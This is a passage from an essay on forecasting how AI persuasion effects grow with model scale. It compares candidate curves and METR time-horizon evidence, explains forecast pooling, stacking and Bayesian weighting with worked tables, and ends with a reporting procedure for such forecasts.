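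Even good benchmark forecasts have errors that would be large for persuasion. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores over a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score over many tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Benchmark points and persuasion points are different units, but Hackenburg and colleagues forecast a gain of only 1.59 persuasion points for conversations over the same increase. Averaging over many issues should reduce errors in persuasion forecasts too, but it can't remove an error that all the issues share.

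### How far this evidence carries to persuasion

METR's exponential curve most resembles the log-linear persuasion curve. Exponential growth in hours is a steady gain in the logarithm of hours, so both curves imply that ability rises by equal steps as developers keep multiplying their inputs. METR's results support that assumption for software work, but they don't show how people respond to each further gain in ability.

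The difference arises because a time horizon can double indefinitely, from an hour to a year and beyond, but the agreement scale limits persuasion effects to about 50 points. A model could therefore keep getting better at finding evidence and answering objections while its measured effect on listeners levelled off. A percentage score similarly flattens near 100% even if models keep improving at harder tasks.

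Even for software, the shape of growth depends on the scale used to measure capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. The persuasion effect has an advantage because it is measured in points of agreement, which is the outcome itself. But equal gains in points may not require equal gains in skill.

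The speed-up in time horizons is even harder to transfer to social capabilities. Developers achieved much of it through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and works best when a computer can check the answer at once. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Checking persuasion requires people, and checking whether an effect lasts takes months. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model that partly avoided this problem, but it added little to models that developers had already tuned.

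Some evidence supports extending these curves to other kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness", such as unclear goals or a need for real-time coordination. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on cleaner ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates for both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, at different levels of performance. However, none of the original tasks, even the messiest, required a model to persuade, cooperate with or compete with people.

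The failure of the S-curve for time horizons should only slightly lower a forecaster's confidence in the 12-point ceiling for single messages. In both cases, a few models at the top of the range determined the bend, and a new training method could raise the ceiling. But Ge and colleagues placed their inflection point only months before the end of their data, whereas the one for messages is near the middle of the measured range. Results from later models also contradicted the time-horizon curve almost immediately, while no published result for single messages has yet exceeded 12 points.

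## Forecasting with several curves at once

None of the tests described so far narrows the choice to a single curve for persuasion, so a forecaster can use several, either averaging their forecasts or reporting them side by side. Averaging has worked well in other fields, but for persuasion the average depends so much on how the forecaster weights the curves that the spread between their forecasts is more informative.

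### What picking one curve leaves out

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, distinguishes uncertainty about a formula's parameters from uncertainty about the formula itself. Analysts usually use the data to choose the best formula and then calculate error bands as if they had known it from the start, so the bands tend to be too narrow.

Searching for a model that fits well can be very misleading. Draper describes simulations in which Adams applied 114 ways of building a regression to data whose predictors were unrelated to the outcome. The p-value, the probability of a fit at least that good arising by chance, should have averaged 0.5. It averaged below 0.01 for every method that used the data to select its predictors, and well below 0.001 for the most opportunistic ones. Comparing five persuasion curves is a much smaller search, but it carries the same kind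 of risk.

For a mixture of curves, the uncertainty has two parts:

total variance = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance between the forecasts

For a model a hundred times larger than the assumed 2024 frontier, the log-logistic curve forecasts a gain of 1.25 points and the power law about 5. Suppose each forecast has a standard error of 0.8 points, the figure for a straight line in the earlier worked example. If the two curves are equally likely, the choice between them accounts for about 85% of the total variance. An analyst who reports only the log-logistic curve omits that share of the variance.

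Selecting a single curve can also be "unstable and wasteful of information", as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) warn in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, because a small change in the data or the criterion can change which curve is selected, and the analyst then ignores the others. In the message data, the log-logistic curve scores best on AIC and BIC, but the logistic curve does best on the leave-one-model-out test.

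### The record of pooled forecasts

In 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight. Averaging works when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so that their errors partly cancel. If n forecasts have the same error variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of

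σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging two forecasts reduces the typical error by 13%, four by 21% and eight by 25%. Averaging more forecasts can't reduce it by more than 29%, because it doesn't remove the error they share.

Results from forecasting competitions strongly support averaging forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a simple average beat the individual methods in the first M-competition, which covered 1,001 data series. In the later M4 competition, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018).

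Combining forecasts helps mainly by avoiding a bad choice. *To combine or not to combine* analysed 3,003 series and found that the best individual forecasts did as well as the best combinations. But forecasters could identify those individual forecasts only after the results were known. When the researchers used a selection rule based only on earlier data, the selected combinations were significantly more accurate than the selected individual forecasts and varied less in accuracy.

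During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them into an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead over 79 weeks, using a score that penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the outcome. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than that of a baseline assuming deaths would stay at the latest weekly figure. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline.

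The best single model had an error 37% below the baseline, close to the ensemble's, but nobody could have identified it in advance. The ensemble was the only model that ranked in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts. But it made the best forecast less often than any other model, as one would expect of an average.

Forecasters don't need many models to get most of this benefit. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, built ensembles of different sizes from forecasts for five European countries. Accuracy improved most up to three or four models and more slowly after that. Choosing the models with the best recent record, or giving them more weight, did not consistently help. Becker and colleagues recommend taking the unweighted median of forecasts from about four to six models.

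These results support pooling as a cautious default. They are weaker evidence of how accurate a pooled persuasion forecast would be, because the competitions and the Hub scored many forecasts over short horizons, whereas a forecast of persuasion at a hundred times today's scale is a single extrapolation far beyond the data.

### How to set the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice and are surprisingly hard to beat. In theory, more accurate methods should get more weight. If one method typically misses by 1 point and another by 2, and their errors are independent, weights of 80% and 20% minimize the error of the combination. But analysts have to estimate the weights from limited data, and errors in those estimates often cancel the benefit, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. For persuasion, nobody has a record of past forecast errors to estimate the weights from.

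The Akaike and BIC weights calculated earlier are based on how well each curve fits by itself, so neither set measures how well the mixture predicts.

Stacking does check the mixture. The analyst refits every curve with one observation left out and records the probability that each curve gives to the missing observation. The weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, are the ones that maximise

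the sum over i of ln( the sum over k of wₖ × p(yᵢ | all the data except yᵢ, curve k) )

Here wₖ is the weight on curve k. Adding a near-copy of a curve hardly affects the stacked forecast, because the two curves share the weight the original had. With equal weights, adding the copy would give that curve's forecast more influence.

Stacking can't solve the persuasion problem with the present data. In the earlier example of a straight line and a log-logistic curve, the best-fitting line stayed within about 0.1 points of the curve, while the AI models scattered around the curve by 1 point. Moving all the weight from the correct curve to the wrong one would raise the expected squared error by about 1% at most, which is too little to detect with 24 models. An analyst could instead choose the weights that best predict larger models in a forward test, but that would leave even fewer results to learn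 from.

Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior probability for each curve and updates it with the data:

weight of curve k ∝ prior probability of curve k × average likelihood of the data under curve k

The average covers all the parameter values the analyst thought plausible beforehand, so the weights depend heavily on how wide the analyst makes this prior range. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a parameter's estimate lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 1,000 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the model's probability by about 100.

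The same thing happens with a prior on the ceiling. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that there is a ceiling. Suppose also that ceilings between 10 and 15 points fit the data five times as well as a curve without one, and forecast a gain of 1.25 points. Higher ceilings fit no better than a curve without one, and for simplicity both forecast a gain of 5 points.

| Range of ceilings considered equally plausible | Probability of a ceiling between 10 and 15 | Pooled gain |
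|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 points | 63% | 2.7 points |
| 10 to 50 points | 25% | 4.1 points |

Both rows use the same data, but the second forecaster allows ceilings up to the limit of the agreement scale and so gives the low ceilings less prior weight. Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the subject to set such priors. We have little such knowledge about persuasion, so a Bayesian forecast should at least show the result under more than one prior.

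Yao and colleagues object more fundamentally that Bayesian averaging suits cases in which one of the candidates is the true model. If none is, the method, like BIC, ends up favouring whichever candidate is closest to the truth within the measured range, and a forecaster could become almost certain of a curve that fails beyond that range.

### The pooled persuasion forecast

The next table combines the two published forecasts for a hundredfold increase in size, 1.25 and 5 points, under six sets of weights. The weights cover only the two curves behind these forecasts, so they differ from those calculated earlier for all five. The corrected rows allow for the scatter between AI models, as in the earlier correction, and the corrected BIC treats the 24 models as the sample. The last column gives the standard deviation due to not knowing which curve is right.

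| Weighting | Weight on the power law | Pooled gain (points) | Spread between curves (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Inverse of leave-one-model-out error | 48% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| BIC, corrected | 39% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| AIC, corrected | 27% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| BIC, as published | 15% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| AIC, as published | 0.3% | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The pooled gain varies by a factor of about 2.5 across the rows, although they all use the same two curves and the same experiment. The published AIC scores leave almost no uncertainty because they treat readers as independent. The corrected rows are rough but more believable.

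Neither curve predicts a gain of 3.1 points, the average of their two forecasts. The average would be the closest of the three forecasts if the true gain is between about 2.2 and 4.1 points, and otherwise one of the curves would be closer. The average can never be the worst of the three, which helps someone who has to name a single number. For most other purposes, it is more useful to give both forecasts with their conditions, 1.25 points if there is a ceiling near 12 and about 5 if there isn't.

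### When pooling goes wrong

Wang and colleagues note that including inaccurate forecasts can make a combination worse. The saturating-growth curve forecasts almost no further gain, and adding it with equal weight would lower the pooled gain from 3.1 points to about 2.1. That drop would be unjustified, because the curve fits the message data very badly.

Near-duplicate curves also distort the result. If the logistic curve forecasts about the same gain as the log-logistic, adding it to the original pair lowers the equally weighted average to 2.5 points. The median, which Becker and colleagues recommend, would be 1.25. They caution that their pool had no near-identical or clearly poor models, so their advice may not apply to a list of curves that has both. A forecaster can avoid double counting by giving equal weight to each class of curve, such as those with a ceiling and those without, and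 splitting that weight among the curves in the class. This also fits Meade and Islam's finding that a class of suitable curves is easier to identify than the best curve.

Errors that all the curves share are a more serious problem. The Forecast Hub's ensembles for COVID-19 cases and deaths outperformed most individual models. But Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that the 95% prediction intervals for cases contained the actual number less than half the time while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. The ensemble for deaths also tended to forecast too few deaths when they were rising and too many when they were falling. Pooling may help least in forecasting a persuasion ceiling, where forecasters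 most want help, because a ceiling would also be a change of trend.

Draper describes a costlier failure from 1980, when a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University compared ten leading models of the oil price. Averaging the models under the group's main scenario gave a price of about $39 a barrel for 1986, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. All ten models predicted the same direction for the price because they used the same assumptions about supply, demand and growth. One of the group's 11 other scenarios resembled what happened, but a forecast based only on the main scenario gave it no weight.

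The persuasion curves also share the assumption that training methods will stay the same, since scale is their only input. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that training models specifically to persuade could raise the ceiling. If a new training method added 3 points, roughly the gap between two versions of GPT-4o in conversations, the two forecasts would become 4.25 and 8 points. Every pooled figure in the table would then be too low, whichever curve was right. Adding more curves based only on scale would not fix this, so the forecaster needs a separate scenario for changes in training, with its own row in the report.

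Finally, an average can be the wrong basis for a decision. Suppose an election regulator can spend £1 million on a safeguard that prevents £10 million of harm, but only if AI messages gain more than 4 points. It is worth buying if the chance of such a gain exceeds 10%. All the pooled gains in the table are below 4 points, so a regulator who looked only at the average would never buy it. A regulator who used the power law's weight as the chance of such a gain would buy it under every weighting except the published AIC.

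A regulator who trusts none of the weights assigned to the curves may prefer to plan for the worst case. The worst case is of little use unless the forecaster has fixed the list of curves in advance and tested each one, because anyone can make it worse by adding a steeper curve.

### A procedure for reporting

These problems suggest a short routine for forecasting a social capability from scale:

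1. **List the curves before seeing the data.** The list should include at least one curve with a ceiling, one without, and a baseline of no further gain. The forecaster should group near-duplicates and write down any weights or priors at this stage. Scenarios for new training methods belong here too.
2. **Run a forward test.** The forecaster drops only the curves that are clearly worse than the others at predicting the larger models. A narrow win in such a small test is no reason to discard the runner-up.
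3. **Show every surviving curve.** Each needs its own forecast and error band. If the report also gives a pooled number, it should state the weights and show the result under at least one other set.
4. **Limit the horizon in tenfold steps of scale.** A reasonable limit is the distance covered by the forward test. In the message experiment that is about one tenfold step, which means forecasting up to 3 trillion parameters from an assumed frontier of 300 billion. The hundredfold forecasts above go a step too far, and a report should label them as illustrations.
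5. **Name the next observation that would separate the curves.** This should include the size of the models, the size of the expected difference and the number of participants needed to detect it.

For single messages, the fifth step can be fairly specific. At 3 trillion parameters, the log-logistic curve forecasts a gain of less than 1 point and the power law about 2.5, a difference of at least 1.5 points. Suppose researchers tested six models near 300 billion parameters and six near 3 trillion, with 200 messages and 2,400 readers for each. Given the scatter estimated in the original experiment, the measured gain would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the two forecasts would differ by a little over two standard errors.

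That study would need about 29,000 readers, slightly more than the original. It would also need models of known size that researchers had tuned in the same way, which rules out most commercial ones.
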